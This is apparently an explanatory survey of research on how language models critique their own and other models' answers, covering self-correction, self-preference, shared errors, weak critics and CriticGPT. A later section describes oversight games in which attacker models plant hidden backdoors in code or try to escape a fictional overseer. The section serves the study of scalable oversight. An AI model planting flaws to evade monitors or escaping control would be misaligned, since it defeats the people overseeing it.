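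GPT-6-astra's top score in the 2026 comparison by Yin and colleagues corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 81%, compared with 54% for PaLM-2-L on code. The gap doesn't measure progress because the tasks are too different. GPT-6-astra wrote checking programs, while PaLM-2-L had to judge short functions by reading them.

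## Finding flaws in one's own outputs and in other models' outputs

A model's self-critique score changes with scale both because the critic improves and because the answers become harder to critique. The 2022 experiment separated these effects by testing critics of different sizes on answers from generators of different sizes. Harder answers mainly affect error detection. Zhou and colleagues found that critics missed substantially more of the wrong answers from stronger generators, but accepted slightly more of the correct ones.

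The invented grid below gives the share of wrong answers that each critic catches, assuming that both critics accept correct answers equally often.

| Critic | Small model's answers | Large model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 50% | 40% |
| Large model | 75% | 55% |

When both critics review the same answers, the large critic's catch rate is 25 percentage points higher than the small one's in the first column and 15 points higher in the second. A chart of self-critique would show only the rise from 50% to 55%.

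The grid can also help to show whether models are especially bad at judging their own work. Let h(c, g) be the share of errors that critic c catches in answers from generator g, with S for the small model and L for the large one:

self-critique effect = [h(S, S) + h(L, L) − h(S, L) − h(L, S)] / 2

Here the effect is (50 + 55 − 40 − 75) / 2 = −5. The rate at which each model catches its own errors is 5 points lower than expected from its strength as a critic and the difficulty of the answers. The formula assumes that the large critic has the same advantage on all answers. If its advantage shrinks on harder answers, the same numbers could arise without any special problem with self-critique.

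### The CriticBench grid

Luo and colleagues made grids of this kind for five sizes of PaLM-2. They included answers from the two smallest models, which they had left out of the main benchmark.

Larger models were better at critiquing their own answers to GSM8K mathematics problems, but self-critique on TruthfulQA and code stayed near chance at every size. Larger critics were generally good at judging smaller models' answers, which Luo and colleagues attribute to smaller models making more obvious mistakes.

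The largest model, PaLM-2-L, was near chance at judging its own TruthfulQA answers, but it clearly beat chance on the benchmark's TruthfulQA questions as a whole, which included answers from three model sizes. It was presumably better at judging the smaller models' answers, so the flat line on TruthfulQA doesn't mean that critics failed to improve.

Even modest self-critique can improve accuracy in mathematics. Luo and colleagues had models answer each GSM8K problem 64 times and took a majority vote. When the vote was close, the model discarded the answers it judged wrong before a final vote. This raised PaLM-2's accuracy from 91.3% to 92.7%, removing 16% of its errors. GPT-4 improved from 95.8% to 96.2% and ChatGPT from 83.5% to 84.0%.

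### Slips and false beliefs

Luo and colleagues suggest that the results differ between tasks because the errors have different causes. Wrong answers in mathematics come mostly from slips in reasoning or calculation, which a model can catch on a second look, whereas those on TruthfulQA come largely from false beliefs that also mislead the critic.

The explanation is plausible, but the question selection counts against it. The TruthfulQA set includes only questions that a model answered correctly between about 0.35 and 2.8 times as often as it gave its most common wrong answer. A model with a firm false belief would almost never answer correctly, so this filter would remove the question. If the same filter was used for the grid, many of the errors came from models that varied between right and wrong answers rather than from models with a firm false belief.

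An undecided model could still be near chance as a critic on factual questions, because reconsidering the question gives it no new information, whereas in mathematics it can redo the calculation. This would also explain the results on code, where many errors are careless mistakes but are hard to find without running the program.

### Asking models to correct themselves

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review their answer and answer again, for up to two rounds. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K and on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. For the last column, the researchers used the answer key to stop the process as soon as the model had the right answer.

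| Model | Test | First answer (%) | After two reviews (%) | With the answer key (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5 | 90.0 | not tested |
| GPT-4-Turbo | CommonSenseQA | 84.0 | 83.0 | not tested |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | GSM8K | 62.0 | 36.5 | not tested |
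| Llama-2-70B-Chat | CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | 36.5 | not tested |

Without the key, every model did worse after reviewing its answers. The key helped because it prevented models from replacing right answers with wrong ones. Let p be the accuracy of the first answers, b the share of right answers that the review spoils, and f the share of wrong answers that it fixes. Then

accuracy after review = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)f

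GPT-4's initial accuracy on GSM8K was 95.5%. Fixing half of its wrong answers would have added about 2.3 points, but changing 2.4% of its right answers to wrong ones would have cancelled that gain. A more accurate generator therefore needs a critic that more reliably leaves correct answers unchanged.

The drop in accuracy depends partly on how the researchers asked for a review, so it doesn't measure critique alone. Llama-2's accuracy on GSM8K fell to 43.5% after one round when they asked it to report any serious problems, but only to 58.0% when they asked it to verify its answer and explain. Llama-2 may have abandoned many right answers because the first request implied that something was wrong.

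GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo kept their first answers more often than the other two models. This could be an effect of scale, but OpenAI had not published their sizes. Some differences are also very small. GPT-4-Turbo's drop on GSM8K, for example, is a net loss of three questions out of 200.

Having copies of the same model review each other's answers was no better than taking a vote. Three copies of GPT-3.5 reached 83.0% on GSM8K after two rounds of debate, which took nine responses in total. A majority vote among nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

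Huang and colleagues did not compare how well models critique their own answers with how well they critique another model's. Their models may therefore have been poor critics in general, rather than especially poor at critiquing their own answers.

### The same error in the user's message

To test for a particular weakness, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put identical errors in two places. In one version, the user's message contained the error and the model replied to it. In the other, the error was in the model's own reply, which the model then continued. A model that corrects the error only in the user's message has the knowledge to correct it but doesn't use that knowledge on its own text. Tsui calls this the self-correction blind spot:

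blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's reply) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

On average, 14 open models without reasoning training corrected 64.5% fewer errors in their own replies than in users' messages.

The table gives the blind spot, in percent, for two Llama models and for versions that DeepSeek trained further on examples of long reasoning. A negative value means the model corrected its own reply more often than the user's message.

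| Model | Trivial questions | GSM8K problems | Errors from real model solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 97.1 | 88.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45.8 | 68.9 | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek reasoning version, 8B | 49.0 | 13.4 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek reasoning version, 70B | 11.3 | −3.1 | −5.0 |

The larger Llama model has a smaller blind spot, but it is also a later release. In these results, size matters less than training. The 8B reasoning model has a smaller blind spot than the ordinary 70B model on two of the three tests, and Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary model, has a blind spot of only 18% on the trivial questions.

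Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. Typical example conversations contain almost no words that signal a correction, such as "wait" or "however", while examples written by reasoning models contain many. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning examples reduced its blind spot by 76%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error, without any training, reduced the blind spot by 89% on average across the ordinary models.

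The experiment measures whether a model corrects itself unprompted, not how well it critiques an answer when asked. Most of the errors were also not the model's own. When Tsui moved errors that models had really made into the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. So reluctance to revise explains at least that share of their uncorrected errors. The models missed the other 90% or so even when the errors appeared to come from someone else, which suggests that they often lacked the knowledge to recognize them.

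*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) reports that models changed their first answer less often when they could see it. A control experiment indicated that they weren't merely copying it.

But a model's trust in its own text can also lead it to change its answer. *Who Flips?* (2026) tested seven models with arguments against their answers. On average, the models changed their answers 7.1 percentage points more often when the argument was labeled as their own. The effect was largest in mid-range models and under one point in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-26B, so it doesn't simply grow or shrink with scale.

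### Preference for one's own text

A model may also judge its own text too generously. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) tests the effect of authorship labels alone. In one setting, models rated how harmful short stories were, with and without a label saying which model had written the story. The ratings became more favourable mainly when the label named the model doing the rating. The text was identical, so better writing can't explain the difference.

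A strong model that prefers its own answers may be right, so bias is harder to tell from good judgment without known correct answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions that had them. Stronger models preferred their own answers more, mostly because those answers were better. But when their own answers were wrong, stronger models were also more likely than weaker ones to prefer them. Reasoning at length before judging reduced this bias.

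That result could arise without any preference for the model's own text. The questions a strong model gets wrong tend to be difficult, and a judge that is unsure about a question might favour a wrong answer whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated four earlier studies and found that this uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average. Half of the reported self-preference results lost statistical significance, though some bias remained.

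### Different models with the same mistakes

Using another model as the critic avoids a model's preference for its own text, but the two models may still make the same mistakes. Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly, and both are right or both are wrong on 90% of questions. They then fail together on 15% of questions, and each fails alone on 5%. If a critic catches an error only when it would have answered correctly itself, it catches a quarter of the other model's errors. If the two models' errors were independent, it would catch 80%.

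High agreement alone doesn't show that models make the same mistakes, because two accurate models will often agree by being right. A measure called error consistency corrects for this:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In the example, independent models would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of questions, so error consistency is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.69. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined the measure to use the models' probabilities and to count different wrong answers as disagreement.

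One study compared each of 130 models with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. The trend was strong on two large sets of multiple-choice questions, and harder questions did not seem to explain it. If the trend continues, using a critic from another developer will offer less protection against missed errors as models improve.

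Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge whether 39 models' answers were correct. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate (51% versus 41% on the multiple-choice version).

The effect was generally weaker in larger judges. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was 0.60 for Qwen2.5-7B as the judge and 0.42 for Qwen2.5-72B. It fell from 0.65 to 0.45 between the 8B and 70B versions of Llama-3.1, but was 0.65 for both sizes of Gemma-2. Goel and colleagues describe the correlation as a bias towards similar models. Shared errors would produce the same pattern, because a judge that gets a question wrong will accept the same wrong answer from any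 model.

### Critics from the same family and from other families

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan et al., 2025) tested 37 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine tasks. Each model judged answers from itself, from other models in its family and from models in other families. The paper measured the benefit of verification by verifier gain, which, like the generation-verification gap, is the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers.

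Gains were largest when models judged answers from other model families and smallest when they judged their own. As models became better at answering, they accepted more wrong answers from themselves and from their own family, but slightly fewer from other families.

The self-critique results again combine the effects of a better critic and harder answers, so what looks like favouritism here may not be. Stronger and weaker models judge much the same answers when they critique other families, but each judges a different set when it critiques itself.

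The gain also depends on how many errors there are to remove, as the generation-verification gap does. A strong model will therefore usually show a larger gain when it judges answers from weaker models in other families than when it judges its own, even if it treats all answers alike.

Lu and colleagues offer more direct evidence that similarity matters. Across 108 pairs of models from different families, critics accepted more wrong answers when the generator's solutions resembled their own. Another 24 same-family pairs showed the same tendency. The analysis doesn't control for the generator's accuracy, so some of the effect could arise because strong generators make errors that are harder to see. Some judges that handle images also favor models from their own family. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), nine of 12 pairings between different Qwen-based models showed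 a positive bias.

Gains were also larger in mathematics, sudoku and 3-SAT than in tests of factual knowledge, as one would expect if checking an answer helps mainly when the critic can work through the problem again.

### Reasoning models check before they answer

Reasoning training has largely removed the blind spot that Tsui measured. The reasoning models in that study had a small or even negative blind spot. Qwen3-14B allows a direct comparison because it can run with or without long reasoning. On average across the three tests, it recovered from an error in its own reply 12% of the time without reasoning and 84% with it.

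A separate self-critique of the finished answer adds little in models trained to reason, such as Qwen3 and DeepSeek. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Qwen3 and DeepSeek gained almost nothing from judging their answers again, probably because they had already fixed the errors they could find. This also helps explain why the result differs from that of Song and colleagues, whose larger base models gained more from self-verification but had no reasoning training.

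Lu and colleagues also compared Qwen models before and after reasoning training. The trained models accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from self-critique, but they gained more from judging other model families. The training therefore seems to have made them better critics but left them able to detect fewer of their own errors.

In the reasoning models from both studies, training narrowed the deficit while the models were answering, but asking them for another review afterwards did not remove the rest. These models date from 2025, so the size of any remaining deficit in 2026 models is uncertain.

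### A different critic of equal strength

A different model of equal strength is probably a better critic than the generator itself if the two make different mistakes, because it can detect errors that the generator would repeat. The size of that advantage is unclear because Lu and colleagues averaged over models of different strengths, and Goel and colleagues measured judges' scores rather than the errors they caught.

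A cleaner test would take two equally accurate models from different families and have each judge both sets of answers. The self-critique effect defined above would then measure the advantage of swapping critics. The test should also measure how often the two models make the same mistakes, since models from different developers can have much the same gaps.

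## Smaller critics checking larger generators

The developer of the strongest model has no stronger critic to check it with. A weaker critic can still help, provided that it accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. Let p be the share of the generator's answers that are correct, a the critic's acceptance rate and d its error detection rate. If the critic discards every answer it rejects, and its two rates are the same on all questions, then

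odds of a correct answer after filtering = p / (1 − p) × a / (1 − d)

Suppose a generator is right 80% of the time, so the odds that an answer is correct are 4 to 1. If a critic accepts 90% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones, the odds for an accepted answer are multiplied by 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, which makes them 6 to 1, or 86% accuracy. If the critic instead accepted 90% of wrong answers, the accuracy of accepted answers would stay at 80%.

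The formula does not require the critic to be as capable as the generator. The result depends on how quickly the critic's two rates get worse as the gap in capability grows.

### Pairing critics and generators of different sizes

Song and colleagues paired base models of different sizes from the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families, using one as the generator and another as the verifier. They measured the generation-verification gap, which is how much the generator's answers improve when they are filtered using the verifier's judgments. With the other model held fixed, the gap grew with the verifier's pre-training compute and shrank with the generator's. When a smaller model checked a larger one, filtering did not always improve the answers.

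They attribute the fall to errors that are harder to detect, but it may partly occur because stronger generators leave fewer errors for the verifier to remove.

Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the acceptance and error detection rates separately. They used GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, each as both generator and critic. The questions were 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 tests of reasoning in ordinary language. Each model answered every question 64 times. The critics then judged eight answers from each set of 64, half of them correct where possible, and explained their reasoning before each verdict.

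Strong generators fail mostly on hard questions, while weak ones also fail on many easy questions, so comparing their errors directly would not separate the effect of generator strength from that of question difficulty. For error detection, the researchers therefore kept only questions that every generator had answered wrongly at least once.

In all three subjects, nearly all critics caught a smaller share of errors when the generator was stronger. Qwen2.5-72B's rate fell from 68% to 17%. Critics mostly accepted more than 70% of correct answers. By the formula above, a critic that catches 68% of errors can multiply the odds of a correct answer by at most 3.1, and one that catches 17% can multiply them by at most 1.2. At the 17% rate, a generator's accuracy would rise from 90% to no more than 92%.

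The trend also held for a much larger critic, Qwen3-235B, and for two Qwen3 models that reasoned at length before each verdict. It still held when Qwen2.5-72B was told to solve the problem before judging the answer.

### Mistakes that look like good work

Errors from strong generators may be harder to catch because fewer are visible on the surface. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini search the wrong answers for self-contradictions, basic mathematical mistakes and missing final answers. The combined rate of these problems fell as generators improved.

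In one problem, two people each pick one of the first six primes, and the task is to find the chance that the sum is even. Llama-3.1-8B correctly wrote that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but then counted those cases as even and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B rejected this answer, which plainly contradicts itself. Stronger generators more often missed a case early on and then reasoned consistently from the mistake, so the critic had no contradiction to find.

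A critic that solved the problem independently would not need a contradiction to detect an error. Mathematics problems have many possible wrong answers, so the critic's answer would differ from the generator's unless it made the same mistake. Qwen2.5-72B caught only 17% of Qwen3-32B's errors, which suggests that it often followed the generator's argument instead of solving the problem itself, or made the same mistakes.

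Faulty answer keys could exaggerate the trend. If the official answer to a problem is wrong, a strong generator's correct answer counts as an error, and a critic that accepts it appears to have missed one. This would happen less often with weak generators, because they are less likely to find the correct answer.

### How difficult questions mislead critics

Zhou and colleagues measured a problem's difficulty by the 15 models' average success rate on it. Critics accepted more of the correct answers on easier problems, but the share of errors they caught showed no clear trend. The two critics that reasoned at length, however, also caught more of the errors on easier problems.

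Critics reject correct answers to hard problems partly because they try to solve the problems themselves and get them wrong. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag containing one ball of each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The chance that the two bags end up with the same contents is 1/3, but GPT-4o calculated 1/5 and rejected a correct solution. When GPT-4o rejected correct answers to hard problems, 39.1% of its explanations contained a solving mistake of this kind.

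Across all problems, models that solved more of them were also better critics, and the relationship was nearly linear. The relationship changed when Zhou and colleagues separated the mathematics problems by difficulty. The figures in the table are approximate.

| How often the 15 models solved the problems | Critics compared | How often the critics solved them | Balanced accuracy as critics |
|---|---|---|---|
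| 20–30% (hard) | Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B | 40% and 60% | 70% for both |
| 40–50% (medium) | Another model and Qwen3-32B | 50% and 80% | 70% and 75% |
| 90–100% (easy) | Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B | Nearly 100% for both | 10 points apart |

On medium problems, models that were better at solving were steadily better at critiquing. On easy problems, nearly every capable model could find the answer, so solving ability no longer explained why some were better critics. The models still differed in whether they could spot a subtle error in a solution they had not written.

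On hard problems, critics that were better solvers were little better at checking solutions. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a critic must pass some threshold of solving ability before it can check solutions to such problems reliably. This is a conjecture, because none of their critics passed such a threshold.

On hard reasoning questions with three options, critics did worse than chance. Suppose a critic always picks a wrong option and rejects any answer that differs from its own. It will reject every correct answer. If the critic and the generator each choose at random between the two wrong options, it will also accept half of the wrong answers. Its balanced accuracy is then (50% + 0%) / 2 = 25%. With ten options, two wrong answers rarely match, so the same critic would score about 44%.

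### How filtering brought a 9B model close to a 27B one

Zhou and colleagues found that filtering answers with GPT-4o removed most of the difference in accuracy between a weaker and a stronger generator. GPT-4o judged all 64 answers to each problem. On 181 mathematics problems, keeping only the answers it accepted reduced the difference between Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B from 10.3 points to 2.5.

These were fairly easy problems, which the 15 models solved 70–80% of the time on average. Across all the problems in each subject, filtering usually removed 30–50% of the difference between a weaker generator and a stronger one.

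Much of such a reduction would occur even if the critic caught the same share of both generators' errors. Suppose two generators have accuracies of 70% and 80%, and a critic accepts 90% of correct answers and catches 60% of wrong ones. Filtering raises the accuracies to 84% and 90%, which shrinks the difference by 40%, from 10 points to 6. If the critic caught only 40% of the stronger generator's errors, that generator would reach just 86%, and the difference would be under 2 points. GPT-4o did catch fewer errors from stronger generators, so both effects probably contributed.

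The Gemma result therefore shows how a strong critic can help a weak generator, which is the reverse of oversight, where a weaker critic checks a stronger generator. Using the strong model as a critic instead of a generator can also save computation. On the same 181 problems, Qwen3-4B filtered by GPT-4o reached 95.4% accuracy, compared with 95.2% when GPT-4o answered them itself. GPT-4o wrote an average of 193 tokens per prompt as a critic and 482 as a generator.

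### Where GPT-4o did no better than a 7B critic

Zhou and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-7B as critics of the same answers. GPT-4o's advantage was small on the easiest and hardest problems, and when the answers came from strong generators.

On easy problems, the small critic and GPT-4o both recognised correct answers, and there were few errors to remove. On the hardest problems, GPT-4o's verdicts were barely better than the small critic's, even though GPT-4o is the more capable model. Both critics missed many errors made by strong generators. On the reasoning questions, both caught fewer than half of the strongest generator's errors. The small critic caught more of these errors than GPT-4o did, though GPT-4o's overall balanced accuracy was slightly higher.

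In all these cases, neither critic raised accuracy by more than about 10 points. A weaker critic can therefore replace a stronger one with little loss mainly where neither helps much. The stronger critic was clearly better when a weaker generator answered problems of medium difficulty, which is where checking helps most.

### Small critics in 2026

More recent tests also find that small critics lag behind. *Blind Spots* (2026) tests models on tasks that they carry out by typing commands into a computer terminal. Qwen3.5-9B made 32 attempts at each task, and each critic picked the attempt most likely to have succeeded. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the critic achieved:

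gap recovered = (success of chosen attempts − success of a single attempt) / (share of tasks with at least one success − success of a single attempt)

Choosing at random scores 0%, and always finding a successful attempt where one exists scores 100%. On one benchmark, small models scored 28–31%, while GLM-5.2, a frontier model, scored 53%. On another, the small models scored 41–45% and GLM-5.2 scored 65%. The small models could solve many of the tasks given enough attempts, but they were much worse than GLM-5.2 at recognising which attempts had worked.

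The generator here was a small model, so the result shows that stronger critics are better but not how well small critics find errors in the output of frontier models. The difference between the two critics might even shrink with a stronger generator, as it did for Zhou and colleagues, if both missed most of the errors.

A small critic's scores can also agree well with a stronger model's overall even when the critic is poor at choosing between answers to the same question. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compares cheap judges with GPT-5.2. GPT-5-mini's scores had a correlation of 0.84 with GPT-5.2's across all answers, but only 0.54 among answers to the same question. When used to choose the best answer to each question, GPT-5-mini achieved 52% of the improvement that choosing by GPT-5.2's scores would have achieved, and the cheaper GPT-4.1-nano achieved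 2%. These figures measure agreement with GPT-5.2 rather than correctness, so a small judge does worse on them when it is right and GPT-5.2 is wrong.

Small models that critique mathematical proofs do worse than frontier models mainly because they miss more errors. According to *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), small open models missed errors 13.3 percentage points more often than frontier models on average, while their false-alarm rates differed by only 1.1 points. In one kind of failure, the small critic corrected the faulty argument without reporting the error, then approved the proof.

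These critics often missed errors that they were able to find. With 12 prompts, each asking for a different style of grading, even small models could reliably identify the errors. Another model checked that they had found the right flaw, which makes it less likely that they rejected the proofs by luck. But asking 12 times also gives a critic 12 chances to object to a sound proof, so the method is useful only if false alarms are rare.

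### Combining many weak critics

Several weak critics can be much better than one if they make different mistakes. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) combined 33 open models with up to 72 billion parameters in a method called Weaver. Some were language models prompted to judge answers, and others were reward models, which are trained to score them. Llama-3.3-70B wrote 100 answers to each question in four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge, and each method they compared chose one answer.

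| How the answer was chosen | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4 |
| Self-verification | 66.9 |
| Plain average of ten leading reward models | 69.1 |
| Most common answer | 72.2 |
| Leading reward model alone | 72.7 |
| Weaver | 87.7 |
| A correct answer whenever there is one | 91.9 |

A plain average of the ten reward models did worse than the best one alone, because the poor critics counted as much as the good ones. Weaver gives more weight to critics it estimates to be accurate. It estimates accuracy from how often the critics agree, using almost no labeled answers.

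Suppose three critics make independent errors, each is better than chance, and each is equally accurate on right and wrong answers. If two critics have accuracies of x and y, they agree with probability

agreement = xy + (1 − x)(1 − y)

If the three pairs of critics agree 62%, 59% and 56% of the time, the only accuracies that fit are 80%, 70% and 65%. The critic that agrees most with the others is the most accurate. Weaver uses a more general version of this method that lets a critic's accuracy differ between right and wrong answers. It also needs a few labelled questions, about 1% of the test set, to estimate how many answers are correct.

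The weak point is the assumption that critics make errors independently, because critics that share a false belief will agree with each other and look accurate. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each added critic helped less than the one before, which they attribute to shared errors on hard questions. Weaver also struggled on very difficult competition problems, where few of the 100 answers were correct.

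In "Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers", "weak" means imperfect, not smaller than the generator. The critics that checked Llama-3.3-70B's answers included models with 72 billion parameters. When the generator was Llama-3.1-8B and no critic was larger than 8 billion parameters, Weaver, the paper's method for combining critics, reached 70.0% accuracy, compared with 57.2% for choosing the most common answer. Neither experiment shows how well a group of small critics can check a large generator's answers.

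The researchers did train one very small critic, with 400 million parameters, to imitate Weaver's combined scores. It kept 98.2% of Weaver's performance on the large generator's answers to a set of science questions. But it learned from larger critics' judgments on the same test, so it could not have been trained without them.

### Errors made to be hard to find

The errors discussed so far are natural ones, which a generator makes while trying to answer correctly. A model could also plant errors that are meant to escape the critic. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of contest in four games between an attacker and an overseer. They gave each model separate ratings in the two roles, using the Elo system from chess:

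overseer's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((A − O) / 400))

A is the attacker's rating in the game and O is the overseer's. If the ratings are equal, each side has a 50% chance of winning. An overseer rated 400 points lower wins 9% of the time.

The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models answered better. They assumed that skill at a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line with general ability, and levels off once extra ability no longer helps. Whether an overseer falls behind therefore depends on both the difference in general ability and how steeply each side's line rises.

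| Game | Overseer's task | Attacker's skill in stronger models | Overseer's skill in stronger models | Estimated success at a 400-point general difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Vote out the one hidden killer | Rises | Rises faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the true side of an argument | Flat | Rises | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a flaw planted in a program | Rises steeply | Rises slightly | 10.0% |
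| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | Mostly flat | Rises | 9.4% |

The last column gives estimates for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. Engels and colleagues calculated them for the best number of steps, all of which must succeed. A judge who guesses in Debate is right half the time, so 51.7% is barely better than chance. The estimates are also extrapolations, because the 14 models tested were at most 274 points apart.

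Nested oversight works best when the overseer has the advantage against an attacker of equal general ability. Suppose that advantage is 600 points in the game, and each point of general ability adds one game point for either side. An overseer 800 points weaker in general ability would be 200 points behind in the game and win 24% of the time. If the gap were split into two steps of 400 points, each overseer would be 200 points ahead and win 76% of the time, so both would succeed 58% of the time. Four steps of 200 points would raise the overall success rate to 68%. If the attacker has the advantage at equal ability, a single check is best because extra steps only add chances to fail.

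The backdoor game is the closest to ordinary critique. The attacker altered a correct program so that it still passed its normal tests but gave a wrong output for one chosen input. The overseer judged the code five times, and the majority verdict counted. Stronger attackers won more often, but only because more of their backdoors worked. The overseer was just as likely to notice a working backdoor from a strong model as one from a weak model.

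Zhou and colleagues found that natural errors, unlike the flaws in the backdoor game, were harder to detect when they came from stronger generators. This may be because a strong generator avoids obvious mistakes, so its remaining errors are mostly subtle. The backdoor game had no such selection, because every attacker had to add a flaw to a correct program. The attackers' skill at hiding the flaw could still have affected detection, but in these models it did not.

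That may not hold for later models. The attackers were models from early 2025 or before, and they were prompted rather than trained to hide flaws. Engels and colleagues note that many of the backdoors were obvious to people. The game also rewards suspicion, since an overseer that flagged every program would never lose.

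## Training a critic compared with enlarging it

A developer who wants a better critic can start from a larger model or train the existing one to critique. To compare the two, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4-type models of several sizes to review code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). They estimated that a model without this training would need about 30 times as much pre-training compute to catch as many bugs. Later work with small open models also found that training can improve a critic more than a tenfold increase in size does, but the equivalent increase in size varies greatly between tests.

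### How contractors trained CriticGPT

The trained critic, CriticGPT, reads a question and an answer containing code, quotes parts of the answer and comments on what is wrong with each. For most of its training examples, contractors took code written by ChatGPT, inserted subtle bugs and described each bug as if they had found it in a code review. They also had a critic model review the altered code three times, and were told to use only bugs that it missed at least once.

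Each contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three by models and one based on the contractor's own description of the bug. Contractors rated each one from 1 to 7 on whether it caught the inserted bug, whether it contained nitpicks or invented problems, and how good it was overall. A reward model learned to predict the overall ratings, and CriticGPT was then trained with reinforcement learning to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

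Inserting bugs avoids a weakness of the 2022 experiment, in which labelers overlooked many flaws. A contractor who knows where a bug is can easily tell whether a critique has found it, and contractors agreed more often about critiques when they had a description of a known bug. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in automated tests. McAleese and colleagues suspect that less consistent ratings produced a worse reward model. If so, much of CriticGPT's improvement came from the inserted bugs rather than from reinforcement learning alone.

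The researchers also trained classifiers that only judged whether someone had tampered with the code. Small classifiers struggled, and performance improved smoothly with size. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. Critics therefore found many bugs that a model trained to give verdicts had missed, whereas in the 2022 summarization experiment, verdicts had reflected more of the model's knowledge than critiques did.

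### Turning a training gain into a multiple of compute

McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT with ChatGPT-style models, which had general training and a prompt asking for a critique. They expressed each model's size as a fraction of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4. Contractors who didn't know which model had written each critique preferred CriticGPT's across the sizes tested and found that it missed fewer inserted bugs. Larger models also missed fewer of these bugs.

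The 30-fold estimate comes from comparing these two effects. Suppose that the share of bugs caught rises in a straight line with the logarithm of pre-training compute C, and that critique training lifts the whole line by g points:

caught with general training = a + b × log₁₀ C

caught with critique training = a + g + b × log₁₀ C

Here b is the number of points gained from each tenfold increase in compute. A model without critique training catches up when its compute is k times larger, where b × log₁₀ k = g. This gives

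k = 10^(g/b)

A factor of 30 means that critique training adds about 1.5 times as many points as a tenfold increase in compute. If critique training added 15 points and each tenfold increase added 10, for example, k would be about 32. If each tenfold increase added 15 points instead, k would be 10, and if it added 7.5, k would be 100. A small error in the slope therefore changes k a lot.

McAleese and colleagues call their extrapolation "naive" because it extends the ChatGPT curve beyond the models they tested. If that curve levels off below CriticGPT's score, no amount of pre-training would be enough to match it. The factor also leaves out the contractors' work, which took several months.

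If developers keep the ratio of training tokens to parameters fixed, compute grows with the square of the parameter count, so a model trained with thirty times the compute would have only about 5.5 times as many parameters.

### Bugs chosen to escape a critic

The test bugs came from the same procedure as the training bugs, so CriticGPT had practised on bugs of that kind. For much of the training data, contractors also had to choose bugs that ChatGPT missed. They may have chosen the test bugs the same way, which would make ChatGPT look worse than on an ordinary sample. For other examples, the bugs had to be ones that an early version of CriticGPT missed, which would instead put CriticGPT at a disadvantage.

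CriticGPT did less well on natural bugs, which ChatGPT had written and human raters had caught. Without the search procedure that OpenAI added for generating critiques, its critiques could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT's. It made fewer complaints, though a larger share of them were true, and it had learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs.

CriticGPT had also received less training after pre-training than the production version of ChatGPT. It caught more of the natural problems and made fewer false complaints than a ChatGPT model trained for a similar time. Critique training therefore helped on natural problems too, but the 30-fold estimate applies only to inserted bugs. Both tests used short pieces of code, mostly in Python.

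### A 7B critic that beats a 72B one

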